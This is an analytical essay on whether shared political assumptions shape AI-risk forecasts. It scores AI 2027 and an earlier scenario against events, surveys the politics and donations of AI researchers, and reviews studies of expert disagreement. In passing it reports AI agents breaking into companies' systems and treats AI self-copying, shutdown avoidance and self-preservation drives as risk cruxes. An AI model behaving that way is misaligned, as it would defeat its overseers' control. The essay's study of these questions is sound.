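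A successful scenario can also leave less attention for others. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance says he read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. He could easily have thought this before reading *AI 2027*, but no cooperative scenario has reached a vice president in the same way.

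Inference Magazine's review of the *AI 2027* scenario calls its treatment of other countries as background extras a "Bay Area bubble view". The reviewer also finds the American leaders unrealistic. In one scene, officials are jubilant that AI could bring a decisive victory over China, but the reviewer argues that anything that weakened deterrence would frighten the leaders of nuclear powers. The reviewer quotes Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, who criticizes the scenario for "burying critical assumptions" and making a frightening outcome seem unavoidable.

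Huang's charge is only partly fair. In a list of takeaways, the AI Futures Project states that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender, and that a race will lead to cutting corners on safety. The reviewer could object to the jubilant officials only because the scenario described their mood. But most readers probably read only the story, so they won't see assumptions stated in a footnote or on a separate page.

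The usual alternative is to write several scenarios at once. The Government Office for Science combined six uncertainties in different ways to get its five futures. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends testing each strategy against several futures because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods predict reliably. The AI Futures Project agrees that policies should work in many plausible worlds, and distinguishes exploring those worlds from testing one plan in detail. It has since published other scenarios, including *AI 2040* in July 2026. Several stories by the same authors are likely to share premises, so the $2,500 for outsiders' scenarios may do more to bring in different ones.

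### The record on politics

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024. After correction of an addition error, 19 were completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The evaluator spent about an hour scoring them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Kokotajlo's colleague Lifland. Still, the essay did well on technology, and the evaluator's impression was that its technical claims were more accurate than its claims about society.

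The tables below cover the main political claims in both scenarios for dates up to the end of 2026. "Right" means the event had happened by December 5, 2026, even if it came early. "Wrong" means it hadn't happened by its date, or that a predicted large public event left no public trace. "Unclear" covers secret decisions, effects that nobody can measure, and periods that haven't ended. The marks rely on public events and on Kokotajlo's own assessment in the interview with Collier, and some are close calls.

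| *What 2026 looks like* (2021) | Date | Mark | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs | 2024 | Right | The main US controls came in 2022 |
| Kamala Harris wins the presidency | 2024 | Wrong | She ran and lost |
| Campaigns rely heavily on AI trained to change opinions | 2024 | Wrong | Kokotajlo concedes that AI propaganda fell well short of this |
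| AI boosts much of the political content on social media | 2024 | Unclear | Bots are common, but outsiders can't measure their effect |
| China's leaders privately bring forward their timetable for Taiwan | 2024 | Unclear | Any such decision is secret |
| Online censorship keeps growing in the West | 2026 | Wrong | X and Meta cut back moderation |
| Countries have patchy, weakly enforced rules on AI propaganda | 2026 | Right | US states differ on election deepfakes, and courts have blocked some laws |
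| The internet splits into left, right, Chinese and Russian territories | 2026 | Wrong | Left and right still share the big Western platforms |
| Each political camp has chatbots with its own politics | 2026 | Unclear | Most models seem similar, but a slight slant is hard to detect |
| AI propaganda helps paralyze Western governments | 2026 | Unclear | Congress often deadlocks, but AI's part in this is unknown |

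| *AI 2027* (April 2025 wording) | Date | Mark | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls keep China short of AI chips | Mid-2026 | Unclear | Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of a better Nvidia chip |
| China starts merging its AI companies into a national project | Mid-2026 | Wrong | No public sign of a merger, and Chinese companies still release rival models |
| Chinese leaders discuss blockading Taiwan and plan to steal a top US model | Mid-2026 | Unclear | Any such discussion is secret |
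| The Pentagon begins contracting directly with the leading AI company | Late 2026 | Right | OpenAI won a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | Unclear | No confirmed protest of that size, but the period isn't over |

Three predictions were right, five were wrong and seven are unclear. The Chinese merger is the least certain of the five marked wrong, because a first step such as sharing research could happen in secret. The Pentagon prediction was better than the table suggests, because the authors also named the type of contract, though they warned that they weren't at all confident about it. On the website, the Pentagon now scales up its contracts in late 2026 instead of beginning them, so it is fairer to mark the original wording.

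Fifteen claims are too few for a precise score, and some were easy to get right. The United States already had tariffs on China and restrictions on Chinese technology companies in 2021, and new technologies usually get patchy regulation. But three of the eight claims that can be settled were right, which is clearly worse than the essay's record on technology.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had got propaganda basically wrong, though he remains unsure how large its effect is. Part of his explanation is that in 2021 many technology companies seemed openly left-wing and seemed to be using moderation to influence debate. He assumed that they would continue, with AI making them better at it, and that conservatives would build their own internet in response. Instead, such moderation fell out of favor, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some companies came to support Trump. Kokotajlo still thinks the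 persuasion techniques he described are technically possible, so his main mistake may have been assuming that the companies' politics would stay the same.

The 2021 essay also shows both the value and the limits of making assumptions visible. Kokotajlo had written that most Americans get their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. The researcher Katja Grace objected that many people over 40 still rely on television, radio and print, and he added her correction to the text, which is how the method should work. Yet one of the longest exchanges in the comments is about whether machines could take apart the planet Mercury to collect solar power. Readers challenge claims that seem strange to them, and in 2021 few of them probably saw anything odd in the assumption that technology companies would stay on the left.

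A scenario can also omit a political event, and the omission won't show up as an error in a table of its predictions. The late 2026 chapter of *AI 2027* includes a protest, a stock market boom and a Pentagon contract, but doesn't mention the midterm elections. Their date was already known, and a forecaster interested in Congress would hardly have left them out.

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of the 2021 essay should increase people's trust in *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he replied. He pointed out that the newer scenario covers fewer years but more technological change, and that forecasters with bold views on AI have done better over the past decade than moderates who dismissed them. These are good reasons to take his technical forecasts seriously, but they don't show that he can predict what a president or the Chinese Communist Party will do.

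The group's own grading doesn't settle this either. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, but it deals almost entirely with technology and business. The closest it comes to politics is finding that the top American companies were up to two months apart, rather than the three to nine months in the story. Most of the scenario's political claims, including the theft of OpenBrain's model and the White House's growing control over the company, are set in 2027 or later.

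## Do the people who write the forecasts share political views?

Few of Kokotajlo's readers seem to have objected when he assumed in 2021 that technology companies would stay on the left. Perhaps most of them were on the left too, or worked among people who were. The available surveys don't report separately on people who write AI forecasts, so the best evidence comes from surveys of the communities around them and from public records of political donations.

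### Alignment researchers and effective altruists

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop work at AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research. About 55% of respondents called themselves progressive to some extent, and four called themselves conservative. The rest held various other views, many of which they described in their own words.

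If these people were a random sample, the true share of progressives would probably lie between 46% and 64%, and the share of conservatives between 1% and 8%, but AE Studio recruited nearly all of them with a post on LessWrong. It promised to give $40 to a safety organization for each eligible response, and 37 of the 93 donations it listed went to AI Safety Camp, a program that many newcomers attend. One respondent, who wasn't sure of qualifying as an alignment researcher, later explained that people at the camp had passed the survey around while the camp's funding was in doubt. The same respondent found in the public data that about 55% of those who had published a paper supported a pause in AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. So on at least one political question, the result depends a good deal on who counts as an alignment researcher.

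Berg and colleagues also gave respondents a questionnaire about moral values. Most scored very low on traditionalism, which covers respect for authority, loyalty and social norms, and high on compassion. Their scores on liberty, which includes resistance to government control and support for private wealth, followed roughly a bell curve. The differences on liberty matter more for forecasting than the agreement on tradition, because liberty concerns how far a government should direct companies. More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and AE Studio found that the liberty score was the most useful predictor of this support among the personality and values measures. Two researchers who vote for the same party could easily disagree about whether the state should enforce a pause.

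Respondents also misjudged some of their colleagues' views, which complicates any claim about what the field assumes. They answered some questions twice, once for themselves and once for the community. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also thought most colleagues saw safety research as incompatible with work on making AI more capable, but most didn't. Their guesses about which research directions colleagues favored were accurate. Berg and colleagues report no such comparison for politics, but people in the field could misjudge each other's political views too. If forecasters write for readers who they assume take the race with China for granted, the race will appear in nearly every scenario, even if half of the forecasters privately have doubts.

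Effective altruism overlaps with AI safety, but it also includes people who work on global poverty and animal welfare. The movement's own 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, of whom 70% leaned left, 11.9% were in the center, 7.3% were libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. The organizers warn that nobody knows the movement's true composition, so they can't tell how representative the respondents are.

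Compared with 2022, fewer respondents placed themselves fully on the left and more chose the center-left or center. The number of respondents fell by about 40%, and one reader suspected that leftists had quit after the movement's scandals. To check, the organizers tracked people they could identify in both years. Of 228 who had chosen "left" in 2022, 154 still chose it and 61 had moved to the center-left. People on the left were about as likely as people in the center to drop out of the data. At least part of the shift therefore came from people changing their answers, though the 2022 figure for the left was unusually high and some of the fall may be noise. The organizers could trace only 12 of the 79 people who were on the right or center-right in 2022, too few to say much about that group.

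### AI researchers in general

Many people who build AI have no connection to either group. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey was about machine consciousness, but the invitation mentioned only AI, so it shouldn't have especially attracted people with strong views on consciousness. They offered $50, and 582 of the 9,407 people who received the email responded. They also asked a sample of the US public the same questions.

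| Group | When | Answers | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers (Berg and colleagues) | 2024 | about 125 | 55% "progressive" | – | 3% "conservative" |
| Effective altruists | 2024 | 2,078 | 70% | 12% | 4.5%, plus 7% libertarian |
| AI researchers (Dreksler and colleagues) | May 2024 | 459 on this question | about 70% | 14% | 16% |
| US public (Dreksler and colleagues) | May 2024 | sample of 825 | 44% | 18% | 37% |

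The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a person can be left of center without calling herself progressive, and the AI researchers come from many countries. Still, AI researchers as a whole appear to include a noticeably larger right-leaning minority than the safety community or effective altruism does.

The response rate was only 6.2%, so the estimate could be far off. If left-leaning researchers were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share on the left would be about 53% instead of 70%, which is still higher than among the public. Low response rates are normal in surveys like this. For *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) received responses from 2,352 scientists at US institutions, 8% of those contacted. Those who answered only after several reminders resembled the early respondents in age, gender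 and job title. This is mildly reassuring, but people of the same age and job can have different politics.

Anyone who infers a researcher's view of AI policy from her party could easily be wrong. The researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues were well to the left of the public, but they were less likely to agree that governments should immediately regulate AI systems that have subjective experience. They split 41% to 40%, while 66% of the public agreed. That question concerns an unusual kind of AI, however, and a Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts found that they shared the public's wish for more regulation in general.

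General surveys of AI researchers are also a poor guide to the people who write about catastrophe. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing about AI that most worried them. Only 3% named a threat to humanity's survival, while about 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Roughly 4% named the concentration of power, and another 4% named regulation, which some thought too weak and others too strong. Researchers who named another worry may still take extinction seriously, but the answers suggest that most AI researchers worry more about problems that scenarios such as *AI 2027* treat as secondary.

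In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 524 researchers who had published at top machine learning conferences whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. They had high trust in international and scientific organizations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. A forecaster with these views might favor an international agency for AI. But the survey measured trust in institutions' intentions, not whether respondents expected the United Nations, for example, to be able to get inspectors into a data center. It also predates ChatGPT by three years, and respondents might rank the institutions differently today.

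### Founders and executives

The people who run technology companies don't necessarily share their researchers' politics. In 2019, the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein published a study of more than 600 technology founders and executives. Unusually, the founders resembled Democrats on taxes and redistribution, social issues and globalization, but Republicans in their dislike of government regulation, especially of the labor market.

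A forecaster with this outlook might readily assume that AI companies will make everyone rich through taxes and transfers, and that regulators will only get in the way. But the study covers technology in general and was done before the current AI companies mattered much. Since then, some prominent founders have moved toward Trump, and others now ask for AI regulation. Donation records are more recent, although they record people's political spending rather than their views.

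US law currently lets one person give up to $3,500 directly to a candidate's campaign for a primary and another $3,500 for the general election. People can give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, a group that can spend as much as it likes on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidate. Much of the AI money in 2026 concerned Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and the main author of New York's AI safety law. Pho and Waldron (2026) reviewed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 for *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

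At Anthropic, the chief executive and the employees who donated supported the same side. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules, and five employees gave it a total of $2.2 million. Forty-five employees gave a total of $254,000 directly to Bores's campaign.

People at OpenAI gave to opposing sides. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a total of $50 million to the pro-Trump group MAGA Inc. and to Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation and spent $6 million against Bores through an affiliate. None of Brockman's employees gave nearly as much, and those whom Pho and Waldron describe mostly gave to the other side. Sixteen of them gave a total of $86,000 to Bores, and three gave a total of $405,000 to groups that supported him. Bores lost the June primary to another Democrat. In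 October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that Brockman had dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, Leading the Future had $31.5 million left at the end of June, while the three super PACs on Public First's side had about $2.1 million between them. The AI industry appears to oppose regulation if judged by the money, but to support it if judged by the number of Anthropic and OpenAI employees who donated, though few did.

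### How few people give the money

The donation database on Transformer's *Anthropic* page lists $5.29 million in gifts from people at the company to AI-related political groups and candidates. Six people, including Amodei, gave at least $4.14 million of it, or about 78%. Pho and Waldron found at least $320,000 in federal donations from people at Google DeepMind, including $250,000 from one engineer.

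Legal limits make direct gifts to campaigns more evenly spread. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 such donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, totaling more than $880,000. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. The three largest donors gave about a third of the total. Even if Anthropic had only 2,000 employees, 70 would be 3.5% of them. Transformer also noticed that many of OpenAI's largest donors seem to work on AI safety. OpenAI's donors are therefore a poor sample of its staff, but probably a better sample of the people who read and write forecasts.

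The Federal Election Commission generally names a donor only once the donor's gifts add up to $200, although smaller gifts can appear if they pass through an online fundraising platform. The threshold hardly affects the dollar totals but could greatly affect the number of donors. If 500 Anthropic employees had each given $199 without appearing in the records, they would add less than 2% to the $5.29 million, but there would be several times as many donors as the 70 or so Transformer counted. Nobody can tell from the records which party those people would have supported. The filings also contain mistakes. They list one person as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of donations, although that person had left for Anthropic in 2024.

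### What a donation reveals

All seven candidates in Transformer's list of gifts from Anthropic employees are Democrats, and together they received about $780,000. Two employees also gave $105,000 to Defending Our Values, a super PAC that supports Republicans who favor AI safety rules. These gifts fit the surveys, but the list includes only groups and candidates connected with AI, so it would leave out a gift to a Republican senator with no such connection. And since Bores was running in a Democratic primary, a gift to him shows a preference among Democrats, which a conservative who wanted AI regulation could share.

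Donors told Curi that their main motive was fear that the industry's money would frighten candidates into silence, not party or any specific policy. One of them, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, has given to both parties. People don't always know or admit why they give, but this explanation fits the timing, since he started donating after Leading the Future had begun raising money.

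Some donations may have more to do with access than with belief. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, reviewed the donations of Tom Brown, who has handled much of Anthropic's contact with the Trump administration. Brown gave $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016 and later gave to two Democratic candidates for Congress, one of whom had the support of wealthy effective altruists. In April 2026, while Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon, his wife began giving the maximum to Republicans. The couple have reportedly described themselves in private as allies of the party. Shultz suspects a convenient rebranding, but the filings would look the same if the change of mind were sincere.

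Donations are even weaker evidence of what people expect. An Anthropic employee who gives $7,000 to a candidate might think Congress will probably pass a strong AI law. Or she might put the chance at 5% and think a small improvement in those odds is worth the money. In the first case she would forecast that the government will step in, and in the second that it almost certainly won't. In either case she might expect companies to keep racing until a law stops them, which would explain why she would pay to have her own employer regulated.

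### Questions that would measure the three assumptions

The surveys support the claim that the safety community leans left and contains very few conservatives, and the donations show that its politically active members want AI regulation. Neither the surveys nor the donations show that the community agrees on how much power the state should have. The surveys all date from 2024 or earlier, before Trump's second term and the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Either event could have changed what people in the field expect from governments.

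The larger problem is that nobody asked about racing, state capacity or the survival of liberal institutions. A progressive can believe that the United States and China will reach a deal or that they never will. Whether her politics affects her estimate of the risk is a separate question, which requires data on both. A survey about the three assumptions would also have to separate what forecasters expect from what they want and from what they hold fixed when they write, for example like this:

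| Assumption | Expectation | Value | Modeling premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A company finds that its newest model deceives its testers, and a rival is two months behind. How likely is the company to delay release by at least three months? | Should the two companies be allowed to agree on a delay? | Did you consider a version of your last forecast in which rivals agreed to slow down? |
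| State capacity | If the US government ordered a training run to stop, how likely is it that the run would have stopped within 30 days? | Should the government have the power to give that order? | Did you consider a version in which officials gave an order and nothing happened? |
| Liberal norms | How likely is it that American voters will still be able to remove a president in 2040? | If AI made everyone healthy and rich but elections ended, would that be a good outcome? | Would your forecast change if elections stopped in 2032? |

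Direct questions have a drawback. Someone who has never thought about whether rivals might cooperate will think about it once a researcher asks, and may then give a sensible answer that played no part in the published forecast. The researcher could get around this by first asking for the overall risk of catastrophe, T, without mentioning competition. Only afterward would respondents give the risk if racing continues, R, and the risk if it stops, S. Their answers imply a probability of continued racing:

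(T − S) / (R − S)

Suppose a forecaster puts the overall risk at 30%, the risk if racing continues at 30%, and the risk if it stops at 5%. The implied chance of racing is (30 − 5)/(30 − 5), or 100%, even if she says when asked directly that a deal is quite possible. If her overall estimate were 25%, the implied chance would be 80%. People don't estimate such risks to the nearest percentage point, so the method works only when racing makes a large difference to the risk. If the two conditional estimates were 30% and 28%, changing the overall estimate from 29% to 30% would move the implied chance of racing from 50% to 100%.

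Recruitment would need to change too. A link on LessWrong reaches whoever sees it. The people who have published a dated forecast or a scenario about advanced AI are probably few enough to invite by name, which would also show how many declined. Each could guess the others' average answer, as AE Studio's respondents did, to test whether forecasters misjudge what their field believes. People with other experience, such as arms control negotiators, former regulators and Chinese AI researchers, should answer the same questions. If nearly all the forecasters put the chance of a delayed release between 5% and 15%, while former regulators ranged from 5% to 60%, the forecasters would share a premise that informed outsiders dispute. The forecasters could still be right, since they know the companies better than most regulators do.

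## Do political beliefs change forecasts of AI risk?

Forecasters could share a political outlook without it changing their forecasts. Researchers can check by asking a politically mixed panel the same question and seeing whether the answers differ by politics. A difference would suggest that politics affects forecasts but would not prove it, because people on the left and right also tend to differ in age, profession and reading habits. A better test would be to change a political premise, such as whether the United States and China keep racing, and see whether the forecast changes. Researchers can also give the same evidence to groups with different politics and compare their conclusions.

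The main studies of why people disagree about AI risk weren't designed to test whether political beliefs change forecasts, although parts of some come close. The most direct test of whether politics affects research results comes from work on immigration, and the researchers involved still disagree about what it found.

### Surveys of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who study or work on machine learning or AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale, and many answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that someone could always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risks. People who saw AI as an agent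 expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field also asked how well respondents knew some ideas from safety research. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But worry could also lead to familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject.

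Field doesn't report asking about party or ideology. The closest question was when, if ever, humanity should build AGI. Respondents who wanted it soon gave an average rating of 3.4 out of 5 to the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who thought it should never be built gave 1.8. So views about policy were correlated with beliefs about the technology. That may be reasonable, because someone who thinks nobody could switch off an AGI has a good reason not to want one. But someone who dislikes technology companies might also be quicker to believe that their products are uncontrollable, and the survey can't separate these two explanations.

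Partway through the survey, each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. The texts included a passage on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but too little to rule out chance. After this stage 87 people remained, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The texts also differed in author, style and subject, so even a clear effect wouldn't have shown that a political premise caused it. One respondent did bring up politics when asked what was implausible or problematic about the reading, complaining that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions on AI while "enemy nations" overtook it.

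Very few of the respondents were safety researchers. The published percentages fit a total of 86 respondents better than 111, and a total of 86 would include only eight safety researchers. Most of them came from the fellowship program that also funded the survey.

The much larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what most worried them about AI, and also compared the answers of different social groups. Women were about twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%). Researchers at companies were more likely than others to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and almost none of them named environmental harm. Some small differences could be due to chance, because O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into 51 categories and had five variables to compare them on. If they tested all 255 combinations, about 13 would look significant by chance. The results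 on hype and the environment are too strong to dismiss in this way, but the result on jobs may be due to chance.

About half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%), much less likely to name hype (2% compared with 10%), and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. "Inevitable" can mean that the technology is certain to work, or that nobody will stop companies from building it. The second meaning is close to the competition assumption, but the survey had no question about which one respondents had in mind.

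O'Donovan and colleagues don't show that political beliefs affect forecasts, because they deliberately didn't ask for forecasts. They think asking researchers to predict catastrophe hides how uncertain and varied the researchers' views are. They mention that Bao's survey of US scientists asked about political ideology, but it measured how people perceive AI's risks and benefits. A person can perceive a high risk without having a particular probability in mind.

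### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast said about AI from 2018 to March 2026. The models sorted each argument's premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The researchers then paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the "root" disagreements, meaning those that didn't follow from another disagreement.

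| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. If optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly because they wanted different things, values should have made up a much larger share. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

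This is good evidence against a simple clash of values, but it doesn't rule out political beliefs as a source of the disagreement, because many political beliefs are causal claims. LeCun relies on a premise about competition when he argues that breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will gain a lasting advantage. Pessimists often argue that technology will outpace human oversight, which is partly a premise about state capacity. In the debate about jobs, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio disagree about whether displaced workers will recover without deliberate government policy. Koçak and colleagues reasonably classify this disagreement as causal too, since they wanted to separate beliefs from values, not technical beliefs from political ones.

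A study of disagreement also can't detect a premise that both sides share, such as the belief that no government would halt AI development.

The speakers were all guests chosen by one host, and language models did most of the classification. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. That supports the accuracy of the extraction, but gives less support to the harder task of identifying the root disagreements. Koçak and colleagues also do not claim to explain why the speakers hold their beliefs. A speaker's politics could have led him to a causal claim that he now defends on technical grounds.

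### Skeptics and worried forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament on threats to humanity between June and October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on short-term questions about world events, gave a median of 0.38%. The two groups argued online and had incentives to be persuasive, but neither changed the other's forecasts much. Their forecasts were closer on near-term technology. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but both dates were too late.

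Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't properly understood the case for AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. The worried participants came mostly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and the wider effective altruist community. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, reading the standard arguments, questioning experts and holding one-on-one calls in which each side had to summarize the other's views.

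The median skeptic's forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. This counts against Field's explanation. If skeptics doubted the risk mainly because they didn't know the arguments, 80 hours should have changed their forecasts more.

Rosenberg and colleagues identified several sources of disagreement. One was how adequately society would respond to dangers from AI, which is a political question. The others were how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, and how hard it would be to kill everyone.

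Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave political reasons. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because they had come to think a slowdown in AI research was more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and said, "I did not really include this as part of my original model."

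These three cases are the best evidence in any of the AI studies that a political premise can change a forecast, and the last shows that a careful forecaster can leave out such a premise without noticing. But three people's explanations of why they changed their minds are weak evidence. The study also coincided with the public reaction to GPT-4 and lacked a comparison group that heard no political news. Politics probably accounts for only part of the gap between the two camps, since even the participant who halved a 60% forecast ended up at 250 times the median skeptic's.

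The project also asked participants how their estimates would change if certain events happened by 2030. It aimed to find "cruxes", the questions whose answers would change people's minds the most. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

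Moderators started discussions about policy change, but the highest-ranked cruxes concerned alignment research, lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Politics could still matter to the forecasts, because the ranking weights each event by its probability. Suppose a forecaster who puts the risk at 25% thinks a treaty would cut it to 5%, but gives a treaty by 2030 only a 2% chance. The expected change in her forecast is less than one percentage point, so the treaty would rank low even though she thinks it would remove most of the risk. A group that considers the AI race almost certain to continue will tend to rank questions about ending it near the bottom.

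Rosenberg and colleagues sorted people into skeptics and worried participants by their forecasts, and their main results don't compare participants by party or ideology. The two groups did differ in general outlook. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants started from the many animals that died out after humans arrived. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the worried group giving a 40% chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI and the skeptics giving 30%.

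Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new information has appeared. That is sensible for each person, but a mistaken premise can last a long time in a group whose members are all waiting for one another to change their minds first.

### Seventy-one teams and one question about immigration

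Social scientists have tested more directly whether researchers with different politics get different results from the same evidence. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams data from an international survey and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social programs. Everyone who finished became a co-author regardless of what they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

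Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter showed a statistically significant fall in support, about 17% showed a significant rise, and the rest weren't clearly different from zero. Before starting, the participants said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. These attitudes, together with expertise and other personal characteristics, explained at most 1.2% of the variation in the estimates. Even after Breznau and colleagues accounted for the design choices they could identify, about 95% of the variation remained unexplained.

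Breznau and the Harvard economist George Borjas reanalyzed the results in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) and reached a different conclusion. They divided the teams by their members' views on immigration law.

| Team's view of immigration law | Teams | Average estimate before adjustment | Average quality score from other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be tougher | 9 | −0.019 | 0.03 |
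| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0.35 |
| Should be relaxed | 31 | 0.014 | −0.33 |

Positive estimates mean that immigration raises support for social programs. After adjusting for academic discipline, skill and experience, Borjas and Breznau found a difference of 0.085 between the estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams, about the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the estimates. Five design choices, including which countries to study and whether to count all immigrants or only recent arrivals, accounted for roughly two-thirds of the difference. Reviewers who saw only a description of each method gave the moderate teams the highest scores.

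Borjas and Breznau say their result conflicts with the earlier one because the 2022 analysis considered attitudes and design choices together. If attitudes affect the results by influencing the design, comparing only teams with similar designs hides the effect. Similarly, comparing only commuters who sat in equally bad traffic would hide the delays that rain causes by worsening traffic.

This is correct but can't be the whole explanation. Breznau and colleagues had also found no significant correlation between teams' attitudes and their average results when they held no design choices fixed. In the table above, the unadjusted difference between the two extremes is only 0.033. It grows to 0.085 mainly because of the adjustment for academic discipline. Such an adjustment can reveal a real effect. For example, if sociologists were especially favorable to immigration but also preferred methods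 that give low estimates, their methods would hide the effect of their politics.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that the adjustment created the effect. Borjas and Breznau's categories put each of four teams alone in its own discipline. A team with no comparison can't influence the estimated effect of ideology, so the analysis effectively left out 80 estimates, which happened to contradict the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl redefined the disciplines to bring those teams back, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes their comment at length. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found a significant effect in only three, which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

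In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that they made a coding error and stand by their conclusions. They also see a possible sign of bias in their critics' record of rechecking more than ten studies and finding every one fragile. But critics would also have this record if they chose studies that already looked weak.

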